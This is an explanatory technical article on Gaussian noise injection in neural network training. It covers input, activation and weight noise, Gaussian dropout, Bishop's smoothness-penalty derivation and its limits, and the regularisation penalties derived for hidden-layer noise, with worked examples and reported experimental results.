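# Gaussian noise injection in neural networks: regularisation, Bayesian interpretations and noisy networks as approximations

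## What is Gaussian noise injection, and where can the noise go?

Gaussian noise injection is a technique for training neural networks. Each training step draws new random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution and adds them to, or multiplies them into, the network's inputs, internal values or weights. The usual aim is to reduce the network's errors on data outside its training set. Practitioners normally switch the noise off after training. The technique dates from around 1990. The best-known related technique is dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal values to zero.

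### Networks, training and overfitting

A layered neural network turns an input x, such as a list of pixel brightnesses, into an output f(x) through a chain of simple steps. Each layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a fixed non-linear function φ to every entry. In the notation of Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*:

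h₀ = x,  hₖ = φ(Wₖ hₖ₋₁)

The entries of hₖ are the activations of layer k, and the entries of Wₖ hₖ₋₁ are its pre-activations. A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The final layer often has no φ.

The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. For a numerical target y, it is typically half the squared error, ½(y − f(x))². For classification, it is typically the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Stochastic gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step takes a new random handful of training examples (a mini-batch), computes how the loss on them changes with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that loss.

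A network with many weights can fit almost any pattern in its training data. It overfits when it learns patterns that hold there by chance and do not help predict new data. The risk is greatest when there are few training examples relative to the number of weights. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, uses "regularisation" for strategies that aim to reduce error on new data, even if error on the training data increases. Many of these strategies add a regulariser to the training loss, which is a term that favours simpler or smoother functions. Weight decay, for example, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights.

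N(μ, σ²) denotes the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². About 68% of draws fall within one standard deviation σ of the mean, and about 95% within two. Multiplying a Gaussian draw by a constant c multiplies its variance by c². The sum of independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances.

The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs or a hidden layer. A small disturbance ε to those inputs or that layer shifts the outputs by roughly Jε. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, usually with respect to the weights. It measures curvature, and its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, measures total curvature. For example, a network with one weight w and loss 3w² has a Hessian of 6. Adding zero-mean noise of variance σ² to that weight raises the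 average loss to 3w² + 3σ², an increase of half the Hessian times the variance. The same noise therefore raises the average loss more where the loss curves more sharply, and most of the theory of noise injection builds on this calculation.

### Three places for the noise

The simplest case is adding noise to the input. The network receives x + ε instead of x, where the entries of ε are drawn independently from N(0, σ²), and otherwise runs as usual.

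Noise on hidden activations repeats the operation further up. Camuto and colleagues write ĥₖ for a layer's value just before its own noise arrives and h̃ₖ for the value just after:

ĥₖ = φ(Wₖ h̃ₖ₋₁),  h̃ₖ = ĥₖ + εₖ

Each layer takes the noisy output of the layer below as its input, so noise from all the earlier layers accumulates by the last layer, scaled by the weights in between. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, also injected noise into the pre-activations, before the non-linearity. The position matters because a ReLU can remove noise added before it. For example, a ReLU unit with a pre-activation of −3 outputs zero, and noise with standard deviation 0.5 added before the ReLU will almost never change that, whereas the same noise added after the ReLU always reaches the next layer.

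Weight noise replaces Wₖ with Wₖ + Eₖ, where Eₖ is a matrix of Gaussian draws. The program computes the loss and its gradient at the noisy weights, applies the update to the clean weights, and discards Eₖ.

Input noise and weight noise both disturb the product of a weight and an input. Murray and Edwards point out in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory* that noise on an input affects all the connections leaving that input together, while weight noise affects each connection separately. Multiplying an input by a random factor therefore has the same effect as multiplying every weight leaving it by that factor. Independent weight noise is instead equivalent to noise on the pre-activations of the next layer. If the weight from unit i to unit j carries independent Gaussian noise of variance σᵢⱼ², the pre-activation of unit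 j carries Gaussian noise of variance Σᵢ σᵢⱼ² hᵢ², where hᵢ is the activation of unit i. Strongly active units therefore pass on more of the noise in their outgoing weights.

### Additive or multiplicative, shared or separate

Additive noise has the same variance σ² regardless of the value it is added to. Multiplicative noise multiplies the value by a random factor with mean 1 and variance σ². For an activation h, this is the same as adding noise of variance h²σ², as Camuto and colleagues note. With σ = 0.5, additive noise typically moves an activation of 10 to somewhere between 9.5 and 10.5, while multiplicative noise moves it to somewhere between 5 and 15. The same additive noise is typically several times larger than an activation of 0.1. Multiplicative noise leaves an activation of zero unchanged.

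A ReLU network can weaken additive noise by rescaling its weights. Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the noise-free function unchanged but halves the effect of any additive noise between the two layers. Multiplicative noise doubles along with the activations, so rescaling doesn't reduce its effect.

The examples in a mini-batch can also either share one draw of the noise or each have their own. With weight noise, sharing takes less computation because one disturbed matrix serves the whole batch, but an unlucky draw distorts the loss on every example at once. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, split the variance of the mini-batch loss into a part that shrinks as the batch grows and a covariance between examples that does not. Separate draws for each example remove the covariance. For a layer with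 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, they would need a million random numbers per example. Kingma and colleagues instead draw the equivalent noise on the pre-activations, which takes a thousand, and call this local reparameterisation. Shared and separate draws give the same average loss and differ only in the fluctuations around it.

### Gaussian dropout

Ordinary dropout zeroes each activation with probability p, the drop rate. In the now common version it also multiplies the survivors by 1/(1−p) to keep the average unchanged. The random factor r is therefore 0 with probability p and 1/(1−p) with probability 1−p, which gives

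mean of r = (1−p) · 1/(1−p) = 1
mean of r² = (1−p) · 1/(1−p)² = 1/(1−p)
variance of r = 1/(1−p) − 1 = p/(1−p)

Gaussian dropout replaces this two-valued factor with a draw from N(1, α), where α = p/(1−p) so that the mean and variance both match. A drop rate of 0.5 gives α = 1, and a drop rate of 0.2 gives α = 0.25. The documentation for the standard software layer, RStudio's *layer_gaussian_dropout*, gives the same rule as a standard deviation, √(p/(1−p)). Here p is the probability of dropping a unit, but *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) uses p for the probability of keeping one, so the formula for α becomes (1−p)/p.

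Gaussian noise and ordinary dropout match only in mean and variance. At α = 1, about 16% of the Gaussian factors are negative and flip the sign of an activation, which ordinary dropout never does. Srivastava and colleagues compared the two over ten random seeds. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the error was 1.08 ± 0.04% with ordinary dropout and 0.95 ± 0.04% with Gaussian factors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 12.6 ± 0.1% and 12.5 ± 0.1%. The MNIST gap looks real but amounts to 13 images out of 10,000, and the CIFAR-10 gap is within the uncertainty. The results are preliminary, as Srivastava and colleagues said, but they support the modest conclusion that the exact shape of the noise matters little on these tasks once its mean and variance are fixed.

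Because the factors average 1, nothing needs rescaling when the noise is switched off at test time. Switching it off still only approximates averaging the network's predictions over the noise. For example, a ReLU unit with a pre-activation of 0 outputs 0, but adding N(0, 1) noise to that pre-activation raises its average output to about 0.4, because the ReLU sets negative values to 0 and keeps positive ones. One can instead leave the noise on, run the network many times and average the predictions. Srivastava and colleagues tried this with ordinary dropout on MNIST. They needed to average about 50 runs to match a single pass through the noise-free network with rescaled weights, and more runs did slightly better, by well under one standard deviation.

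### Other noise in training

Stochastic gradient descent is already noisy because each mini-batch gives a slightly different gradient. Some methods add further noise to the weight updates, and Jim, Horne and Giles report that Mpitsos and Burton (1992) achieved faster learning this way. Noise added to the updates stays in the weights and accumulates from step to step, whereas injected weight noise lasts for only one gradient calculation.

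Adding noise to the labels does not, on average, favour one network over another under squared error. If the noise η has mean zero and variance s², and is independent of everything else, the average of (y + η − f(x))² is (y − f(x))² + s², and the extra s² does not depend on the weights. In *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (1996), Guozhong An derived the objective functions for noise in each position and found that weak output noise only adds a constant, while input noise and weight noise both favour smoothness.

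### Origins

*Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* traces regularisation with noisy inputs to Sietsma and Dow's 1991 paper "Creating artificial neural networks that generalize". Gaussian noise on the weights is slightly older. Hanson's *Meiosis Networks* (1989) gave every weight a mean and a standard deviation and sampled its value on each forward pass. Errors widened each weight's distribution, and a decay factor below 1 then shrank it, so the network became deterministic as it settled on a solution.

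Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), also learned one mean and one variance per weight. Their noise had no built-in decay to zero, so a weight could stay very imprecise if this did not make the predictions worse. They justified this by counting the information needed to transmit the weights.

Murray and Edwards, whose fuller journal paper appeared in 1994, came from electrical engineering and had inaccurate analogue chips in mind. Their noise was uniform rather than Gaussian and proportional to the size of each weight, and they reduced it to 1% as training converged. Their networks distinguished eyes from other patches of unseen face images with 67.9% accuracy without noise and 75.4% with noise of up to 40%. They trained 35 networks at each noise level but reported no spread for these figures.

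Dropout was introduced in 2012. Wang and Manning (2013) observed in *Fast dropout training* that a unit's pre-activation under dropout is a sum of many random terms, and so is roughly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Sampling from that Gaussian directly, or integrating over it, made training about ten times faster. Srivastava and colleagues then multiplied the activations themselves by Gaussian noise. *Dropout is a special case of the stochastic delta rule* (2018) argues that Hanson's method already contained dropout. The two methods are clearly similar, though Hanson drew noise separately for each weight, while dropout applies the same random factor to all of a unit's outgoing connections.

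### Smearing the data

Reed and Marks (1999), in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, say that noise helps because it blurs the data. The network never receives exactly the same input twice, so it cannot simply memorise the examples.

Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, made the blur exact. Pick a training point xᵢ at random, add noise of standard deviation σ, and keep its label yᵢ. Each point becomes a cloud, and the function with the lowest average squared error on the clouds is a weighted average of the labels,

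m(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/σ) / Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/σ)

where K is the bell curve. Suppose there are two training points, x = 0 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1. With σ = 0.1 the clouds barely touch, and m(0) is practically 0. With σ = 0.5 it is 0.12, and with σ = 2 it is 0.47, by which point the noise has washed out nearly all the difference between the two examples.

Their experiments were small. On a two-class problem with 44 training examples, a network with 44 weights misclassified 28.1% of new cases after ordinary training and 18.9% after training on noisy copies of the examples. The best possible classifier would misclassify 11.6%. The formula for m(x), used without a network, misclassified 20.1%, and on a curve-fitting task the formula beat the network trained with noise. These results are what one would expect if smoothing accounts for most of the benefit. Bishop's 1995 analysis recast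 the smoothing as a penalty on the network's derivatives. Noise on hidden activations similarly blurs the network's internal representation of each point. Noise on the weights perturbs the network itself, so training favours weights that still fit the data when they change slightly.

Two larger claims rest on these methods. The first is that training a network with noisy weights is approximate Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts from a probability distribution over the weights, the prior, and updates it with the data to give another, the posterior. On this view, the distribution of the noisy weights is a rough posterior. Kingma and colleagues offer "a firm Bayesian justification" for dropout along these lines. The second claim is that a network with a little internal noise behaves so much like the deterministic network people use in practice, which always gives the same output for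 the same input and weights, that findings about the noisy network also apply to the deterministic one.

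## Why does noise on the inputs act as a smoothness penalty?

### Linear regression

A linear model predicts w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. Adding noise ξ to the inputs moves the prediction by w·ξ. If the entries of ξ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², this movement has mean zero and variance σ²|w|², where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. Writing E for the average over the noise, the loss on one example becomes

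½E(y − w·(x + ξ))² = ½(y − w·x)² + ½σ²|w|²

The cross term averages to zero, so the formula is exact for any noise level. The right-hand side is the ridge regression loss, where ridge regression is linear regression with weight decay.

For example, if w = (3, 1) and σ² = 0.1, then |w|² = 9 + 1 = 10 and the penalty is ½ × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5. The larger weight accounts for 0.45 of it. Training shrinks the weights to reduce the penalty, with a small loss of accuracy. With a single weight whose true value is 3, and inputs whose mean square is 1, the best weight under the same noise is 3/1.1, or about 2.73.

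The weights of a linear model are also its slopes, since wᵢ is the change in output per unit change in input i. Noise therefore penalises steepness. A non-linear network can curve, so its slope varies with the input, which complicates the calculation.

### Bishop's derivation

The standard analysis for non-linear networks comes from Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. It assumes small noise, so that a Taylor expansion describes the network near each input. For a network with one output,

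f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

The next step puts this into the loss ½(f(x + ξ) − y)² and averages over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ vanish because the noise has mean zero. Products of noise on two different inputs vanish because the two are uncorrelated. Each ξᵢ² averages to σ². To order σ², the average loss is

½(f − y)² + ½σ² Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + ½σ² (f − y) Σᵢ ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

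The middle part is a slope term, the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. The last part is a curvature term, which also depends on how far the output is from the label.

Suppose f(x) = x² and a training example has x = 1 and label 0. The slope is 2, the second derivative is 2 and the misfit is 1, so the slope term is 2σ² and the curvature term is σ². With σ² = 0.01, the formula gives an average loss of 0.53, and the exact value is 0.53015. Bishop's published formula has an extra ½ in front of the curvature term, which would give 0.525. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (Rifai, Glorot and colleagues, 2011) has the correct factor.

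Bishop credits Webb (1993) with an earlier version of the two-term result. He wanted to remove the curvature term because it takes a lot of computation to differentiate and can be negative. If the output at a training point is too low, upward curvature there raises the average output over the noisy copies towards the label, so the term rewards curvature. Rifai and colleagues warn that the term may encourage very high curvature where predictions are consistently too high or too low. The two-term formula has no lower bound, although the true noisy loss is an average of squares and can never be negative.

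Bishop's argument for dropping the term has three steps:

1. Average over the labels that occur at a given x. The misfit f(x) − y becomes f(x) − E[y|x], where E[y|x] is the mean label at x.
2. Without noise, the function with the lowest squared error is E[y|x] itself. The noise adds a penalty of order σ², so it moves the best function by an amount of order σ².
3. At the new minimum the averaged misfit is therefore of order σ², and the curvature term multiplies it by another σ². The result is of order σ⁴, which is negligible for small noise.

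Individual misfits can still be large, as long as they average out at each x. Only the slope term survives:

½σ² × the average over the data of Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

Penalties on squared derivatives are called Tikhonov regularisers, which explains Bishop's title. For a linear model, the penalty is again the ridge penalty. Camuto and colleagues extend the approach to noise on hidden layers.

For a yes-or-no classifier trained with cross-entropy, f is the probability of "yes", and the same argument gives

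½σ² × the average over the data of Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² / (f(1 − f))

Most classifiers compute f by applying a sigmoid to an unbounded score a. In terms of a, the penalty is ½σ² f(1 − f) Σᵢ (∂a/∂xᵢ)². The factor f(1 − f) is 0.25 when f = 0.5 and about 0.01 when f = 0.99, so noise mainly flattens the score where the prediction is uncertain.

Bishop concluded that three procedures are equivalent for small noise: training on noisy inputs, training on clean inputs with the slope penalty, and training on clean inputs and then correcting the weights once. The correction is −σ²H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights and g is the gradient of the penalty before multiplication by σ². In the one-weight example above, this correction changes the weight from 3 to 2.7, close to the exact value of 2.73. In the technical report *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*,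 Bishop recommended explicit regularisation over noise for most practical applications.

### The curvature term does not quite vanish

The third step has a gap. The location of a minimum depends on how the terms change, and a term that is tiny at a point can still change quickly around it. The curvature term is close to zero near f(x) = E[y|x], but its rate of change there is of order σ², like the slope term's. Dropping it can therefore move the minimum enough to matter.

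For example, suppose the correct output is sin(kx), the inputs are spread evenly over many whole waves, and the network is flexible enough to fit the wave perfectly. With noise on the inputs, the best function is a lower wave, a·sin(kx), with height exactly a = exp(−σ²k²/2). The slope penalty alone gives a = 1/(1 + σ²k²), and keeping both terms gives a = 1 − σ²k²/2.

| σ²k² | Exact height with noisy inputs | Slope penalty alone | Slope and curvature terms |
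|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.951 | 0.909 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.200 | −1.000 |

For small noise, the slope penalty reduces the wave's amplitude about twice as much as the noise does. Halving the penalty would correct this case but make the penalty wrong for linear regression, where there is no curvature and the full penalty is exact. Bishop's claim that the two methods share a minimum to order σ² therefore does not hold in general. The qualitative conclusion is more reliable, since both methods flatten the function and flatten rapid waves more than slow ones.

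An (1996) reached a similar view in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, whose abstract describes the penalties from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those used in regularisation. Hua, Lowey and colleagues (2006), in *Noise-injected neural networks show promise for use on small-sample expression data*, summarise the objection that the omitted term can have either sign and can be ignored only if the network fits well or is very smooth. The wave example supports An and suggests that a good fit is not enough to justify ignoring the term, since the noise-free network there fits perfectly. Smoothness does help, because both the effect of the noise and the error in the approximation shrink as k decreases. In An's simulations, input noise nevertheless improved generalisation on both a regression and a classification problem.

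Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, avoids the Taylor expansion at first. Leen considers any random change to the inputs that should leave the label alone, such as a small rotation of an image. Writing x′ for the changed input, the squared error splits exactly:

(y − f(x′))² = (y − f(x))² + (f(x′) − f(x))² − 2(y − f(x))(f(x′) − f(x))

The middle term on the right penalises any change in the output. The last term measures the correlation between that change and the misfit. Its average is zero if the output does not change, or if f(x) = E[y|x]. Leen drops this term for small changes by the same argument as Bishop, which leaves the same gap. But Leen also points out that the gap disappears when many settings of the weights give f(x) = E[y|x]. The correlation term is then zero for all of them, so among these equally good fits, the noisy loss is lowest for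 the one whose output changes least.

### Large noise, few examples and inflexible networks

In the bottom row of the table, where the noise is large, the two-term formula turns the wave upside down, while the exact answer is a very low wave. *Noise Injection* (Grandvalet, 1997) relates Gaussian noise to the heat kernel, the function that describes how heat spreads from a point. Averaging over noise blurs a function as diffusion blurs a temperature pattern. The accuracy of a Taylor expansion depends on how smooth the network is overall, so "small" noise means small relative to the distance over which the function bends.

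The effect of large noise can be calculated directly for some networks. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, note that in networks with one hidden layer, making the sigmoid units less steep has an effect similar to input noise, without the need to average over many noisy samples. If the sigmoid is the cumulative Gaussian curve, averaging its output over the noise is exactly equivalent to dividing w·x by √(1 + σ²|w|²). With w = (3, 1) and σ² = 0.1, the divisor is √2. Units with large weights lose the most steepness, much as they do under weight decay.

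A shortage of data causes a different problem. The penalty applies only at the training points, whereas conventional regularisation, as Reed and Marks observe, usually tries to keep the function smooth everywhere. A flexible network can therefore be arbitrarily steep between the points. In the earlier two-point example of Koistinen and Holmstrom's formula, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the best function stays below 0.001 until x = 0.4, then rises sharply and is above 0.999 from x = 0.6. Its slope halfway between the points is 25, compared with 1 for a straight line joining them. The function is almost flat at both training points, so the slope penalty is practically zero.

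Noise can still help when data are scarce. Reed and Marks trained a network with 671 weights on 31 points. Without noise, the boundary between the two classes was convoluted. Adding noise of standard deviation 0.1, with the same starting weights and training time, made it much smoother. This is a single example, but Hua and colleagues ran extensive simulations with 10 to 100 training examples and found that noise helped most in the smallest samples. On a mildly non-linear problem with five inputs, the noise-trained network had the lowest error of all the methods tested up to 60 examples. From 70 examples, it was a close second to quadratic discriminant analysis, the classifier whose form suits that problem exactly. Networks trained without noise did poorly at every sample size. Because Bishop's formula assumes plentiful data, these results don't confirm it, and the blurring of the training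 points explains them better.

The remaining condition is that f can equal E[y|x], and an inflexible network does not meet it. Its misfit stays large however small the noise is, so the curvature term cannot be neglected. In the x² example, that term made up a third of the penalty. Linear regression is an exception because its second derivatives are zero, so the ridge formula holds even when the line fits badly.

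### Noise compared with an explicit penalty

If the equivalence were useful in practice, training with noise and training with a slope penalty should give similar error rates. Rifai and colleagues compared them on three sets of handwritten digits: MNIST, a black-and-white version of MNIST, and the smaller USPS set. They used networks with one or two hidden layers of 400 to 1,000 units. The best noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The test errors were:

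| Training method | MNIST | Black-and-white MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| Weight decay | 1.66% | 2.20% | 5.60% |
| Input noise | 1.33% | 1.70% | 4.85% |
| Slope penalty | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
| Noise and slope penalty | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.60% |

On MNIST, training with noise and training with the slope penalty give error counts that differ by two images out of 10,000. Both methods clearly improve on no regularisation, and both beat weight decay, which penalises weights regardless of the slopes they produce at the data. This is good evidence that the slope penalty captures most of the practical benefit of noise on these tasks, though the two methods could have similar error rates without learning the same function.

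Combining noise with the slope penalty did slightly better still. Rifai and colleagues combined them because, they argue, a slope penalty evaluated at noisy inputs also discourages curvature, and so keeps the function flat further from each training point. The extra gain on MNIST was 12 images, and they report no spread over repeated runs, so it is weak evidence for that explanation. ReLU networks benefited less from noise than from the slope penalty alone.

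Two methods with similar minima can still train differently. Leen cautioned that the equivalence concerns only the best weights and that training might behave differently. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) found such a difference in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*. They studied the gradient for the first layer of a two-layer network when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in the others. Two components dominate this gradient, and each moves every hidden unit's weights along a single shared direction. For the residue component, the network's current errors determine that direction. For the data-spike component, it is the direction in which the inputs vary most.

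Input noise strengthens the residue component, while a Jacobian penalty strengthens the data-spike component, so the two supposedly equivalent regularisers push the first layer towards different features. Sonthalia and colleagues support their theory with experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the theory describes individual gradient steps and doesn't establish how far apart the networks end up after full training.

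### An equivalence that does not need small noise

In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) obtained a precise result for noise of any size by simplifying the network to a random feature model. This is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights F are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights w. Its output is f(x) = w·φ(Fᵀx), where φ is the activation function. Before training, they made ℓ copies of each input and added Gaussian noise of standard deviation Δ to each copy.

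Because the output is linear in w, averaging over the noise works much as it does in linear regression. The loss splits exactly into the error of the noise-averaged features and a penalty ½wᵀCw, where C is the covariance that the noise creates among the features. In general C differs from one example to the next. Dhifallah and Lu show that when the numbers of inputs, features and examples are all large, and ℓ grows more slowly than they do, a single matrix can take its place:

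R = c₁² FᵀF + c₂² I

Here I is the identity matrix, c₁² is the part of a feature's noise variance that follows the input noise linearly, and c₂² is the rest. The noisy problem becomes ridge regression with the penalty ½wᵀRw and a modified activation function. The c₂² term is ordinary weight decay. The c₁² term penalises |Fw|², which measures how steeply the linear part of the network responds to its inputs.

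In one of Dhifallah and Lu's experiments, φ is the sign function, which outputs −1 or 1, and Δ = 1, as large as the spread of the inputs. The formulas then give c₁² ≈ 0.32 and c₂² ≈ 0.35. The experiment also included explicit weight decay with coefficient 0.001, so the noise added more than 300 times as much regularisation. Bishop's slope penalty would be zero here, because the sign function is flat everywhere except at its jump, but large noise still regularises the network by carrying inputs across the jump.

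The test error also depends on the number of noisy copies of each training example. Without noise, it peaks when there are about as many features as training examples, which is just enough to fit every label. With ℓ noisy copies of each example, there are ℓ times as many points to fit, so the peak moves to about ℓ times as many features. A network with enough features can memorise a fixed set of noisy copies. Drawing fresh noise at every step corresponds to letting ℓ grow, and in the simulations 180 copies already came close to the limiting formula.

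The result depends on a conjecture that certain combinations of features become jointly Gaussian in large models. Simulations agree closely with its predictions, and other researchers have proved a special case without noise. The result also assumes Gaussian inputs and an untrained first layer, so it does not cover changes in the features.

### Noise that follows the data

Real inputs rarely fill the input space. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and recognisable images lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, of much lower dimension. Ordinary Gaussian noise is isotropic, meaning that it has the same variance in every direction, so most of it points away from this surface. If the surface has 10 dimensions and the image has 784 pixels, only about 1.3% of the noise's average squared length lies along the surface. The rest flattens the network's output in directions in which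 the data hardly vary. This helps with certified robustness, which guards against disturbances in any direction, but does little for predictions on ordinary data.

Isotropic noise can also be misleading when the data lie on a tightly folded surface. The Swiss roll, for example, is a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, so points on neighbouring layers are close in space but far apart along the sheet. Noise can push a point towards the next layer and leave it with a label that is wrong there.

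*Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) proposes three alternatives. Tangent noise removes the part of each Gaussian draw that is perpendicular to the surface. If the network already fits its labels, this penalises only the slope along the surface, to order σ². Because a straight step still leaves a curved surface slightly, geodesic noise takes the same step along the surface's shortest path. Brownian noise takes many small random steps on the surface.

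Jacobsen and colleagues tested these kinds of noise on six surfaces in three-dimensional space, usually with 200 training points and always with five training runs. They tuned the noise level separately for each method. On the Swiss roll, isotropic noise did not reduce the squared error relative to training without noise (ratio 1.00 ± 0.19). Tangent noise reduced the ratio to 0.62 ± 0.07, and geodesic and Brownian noise, which follow the surface, reduced it to 0.47 ± 0.06 and 0.46 ± 0.06.

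The other five surfaces showed no clear benefit. On a deformed sphere, Brownian noise gave 0.92 ± 0.23 and isotropic noise 1.08 ± 0.26, a difference well within the uncertainty. On a thin ring, every kind of noise gave a higher average error than no noise, but these differences were also within the uncertainty. Results with geodesic and Brownian noise depended less on the noise level on the Swiss roll and the deformed sphere.

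All six surfaces are two-dimensional, so two-thirds of the isotropic noise already lay along them. Jacobsen and colleagues expect larger gains in high-dimensional data, where that share is much smaller, but did not test this. Their methods also need a mathematical description of the surface. For images or text, that description would first have to come from a model of the data.

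## What does noise on hidden activations penalise?

Noise on a hidden layer penalises the slope of the network's output with respect to that layer's activations, much as Bishop's penalty does for the inputs. Camuto and colleagues derived the penalty for a network of L layers with independent additive noise at every layer from the input (layer 0) to layer L − 1. The final layer has no added noise and no non-linearity.

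### How the noise adds up

Let eₖ be the total disturbance at layer k, and let Aₖ be the matrix of derivatives of layer k's activations with respect to those of the layer below. For small noise,

e₀ = ε₀,  eₖ ≈ εₖ + Aₖeₖ₋₁

Repeating this step up to the output gives a total disturbance δ ≈ Σₖ Jₖεₖ, where k runs from 0 to L − 1. The Jacobian of the outputs with respect to layer k, Jₖ, is the product of the A matrices above that layer.

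A Taylor expansion then gives the effect on the loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, and H the Hessian with respect to the same outputs (not the weights). The loss changes by about g·δ + ½δᵀHδ. The approximate δ averages to zero, so the first term disappears. Products of noise from two different layers also average to zero, because the layers' noises are independent. What remains is

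R = ½ Σₖ σₖ² Tr(JₖᵀHJₖ)

averaged over the training examples, where σₖ² is the noise variance at layer k and Tr is the trace. The average noisy loss is the clean loss plus R plus a remainder C, which holds everything the approximations left out.

In a linear network with one unit per layer and three weights all equal to 2, the output changes by 8 per unit of input, by 4 per unit of the first hidden activation and by 2 per unit of the second. With squared error and σ² = 0.1 at the input and both hidden layers, R is ½ × 0.1 × (64 + 16 + 4) = 4.2. C is zero because the network is linear.

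### Squared error and cross-entropy

For half the squared error, H is the identity matrix, and the penalty becomes

R = ½ Σₖ σₖ² ‖Jₖ‖²

where ‖Jₖ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Jₖ. To first order, this is half the variance that the noise adds to the outputs.

For cross-entropy, the outputs are scores, one per class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities p. The diagonal entries of H are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the others are −pᵢpⱼ. H does not depend on the correct label, and R is never negative. Suppose a small change in one activation moves the class scores at rates v₁, v₂ and so on. That activation's contribution to Tr(JₖᵀHJₖ) is then

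Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ)²

which is the variance of the rates under the predicted probabilities. Moving every score by the same amount costs nothing, as it should, because the probabilities do not change. With two classes the expression is p(1 − p)(v₁ − v₂)², which matches Bishop's penalty for a yes-or-no classifier.

Camuto and colleagues simplify further by keeping only the diagonal of H. This works if the gradients of different class scores are nearly perpendicular. Their plots for small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) show that the products of different classes' gradients were small, though less so at the input. But the approximation can give half the correct penalty, as it does when two classes are equally likely and their scores move in exactly opposite directions.

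### Fast waves and late layers

Camuto and colleagues draw two conclusions from the formula. The first is that noise penalises high-frequency functions, which oscillate rapidly. The wave sin(ωx) has a mean squared slope of ω²/2, so doubling its frequency quadruples its penalty. For a hidden layer, the frequency describes how quickly the output oscillates as that layer's activations change, which can differ from how quickly it oscillates as the input changes.

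They also express the penalty as an integral over frequencies, blurred to reflect where the data lie. Their formula takes the absolute value of a quantity inside the integral that can be negative or complex when the data are unevenly spread, so it is strictly an upper bound on the penalty. The penalty favours low frequencies either way.

They also conclude that later layers receive the most regularisation. The last layer's derivatives appear in all L Jacobians, while the first layer's appear only in J₀. In the three-weight example, doubling the first weight and halving the last leaves the function unchanged but lowers R from 4.2 to 3.45.

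To test this, Camuto and colleagues trained six-layer ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. With noise, the size of the active weights and the trace of the weight matrices both fell from each layer to the next. Neither pattern appeared without noise. They interpret this as evidence that each layer computes a smoother function than the one before. The three-weight example suggests a simpler explanation: training may have shrunk the weights in late layers and enlarged those in early ones without making the whole function smoother. The trace is also a poor measure here because reordering the units in a hidden layer can change it without changing the function the network computes.

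### Testing the penalty against real noise

Camuto and colleagues first checked whether R is larger than the remainder. They took 250 random initialisations of a six-layer network with 256 units per layer and tried noise variances of 0.1, 0.25, 1 and 4. They estimated the average noisy loss from 1,000 noise draws, then subtracted the clean loss and R to get the remainder. R was larger in every case, both on CIFAR-10 and on a regression task with Boston house prices. In ten networks, R also stayed larger than the absolute value of the remainder through the first 100 training steps. These are favourable conditions, because wide networks behave almost linearly early in training. The test is also loose, since a remainder of 0.9R would pass.

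Training on the penalty R is a stricter test. One experiment compared networks trained with noise of variance 0.1 to networks trained without noise but with R added to the loss. On SVHN, the two methods gave nearly identical test losses throughout training, for both fully connected and convolutional networks, and these losses differed clearly from those of networks trained with neither noise nor R. In smaller networks, the trace of the weight Hessian also followed nearly the same path under both methods. This does not establish that the networks took the same route through weight space, because networks with different weights can have the same loss and Hessian trace. It is still good evidence that R accounts for most of the effect of modest noise, because training on R has none of the random, sometimes heavy-tailed, fluctuations that injected noise adds to the gradient.

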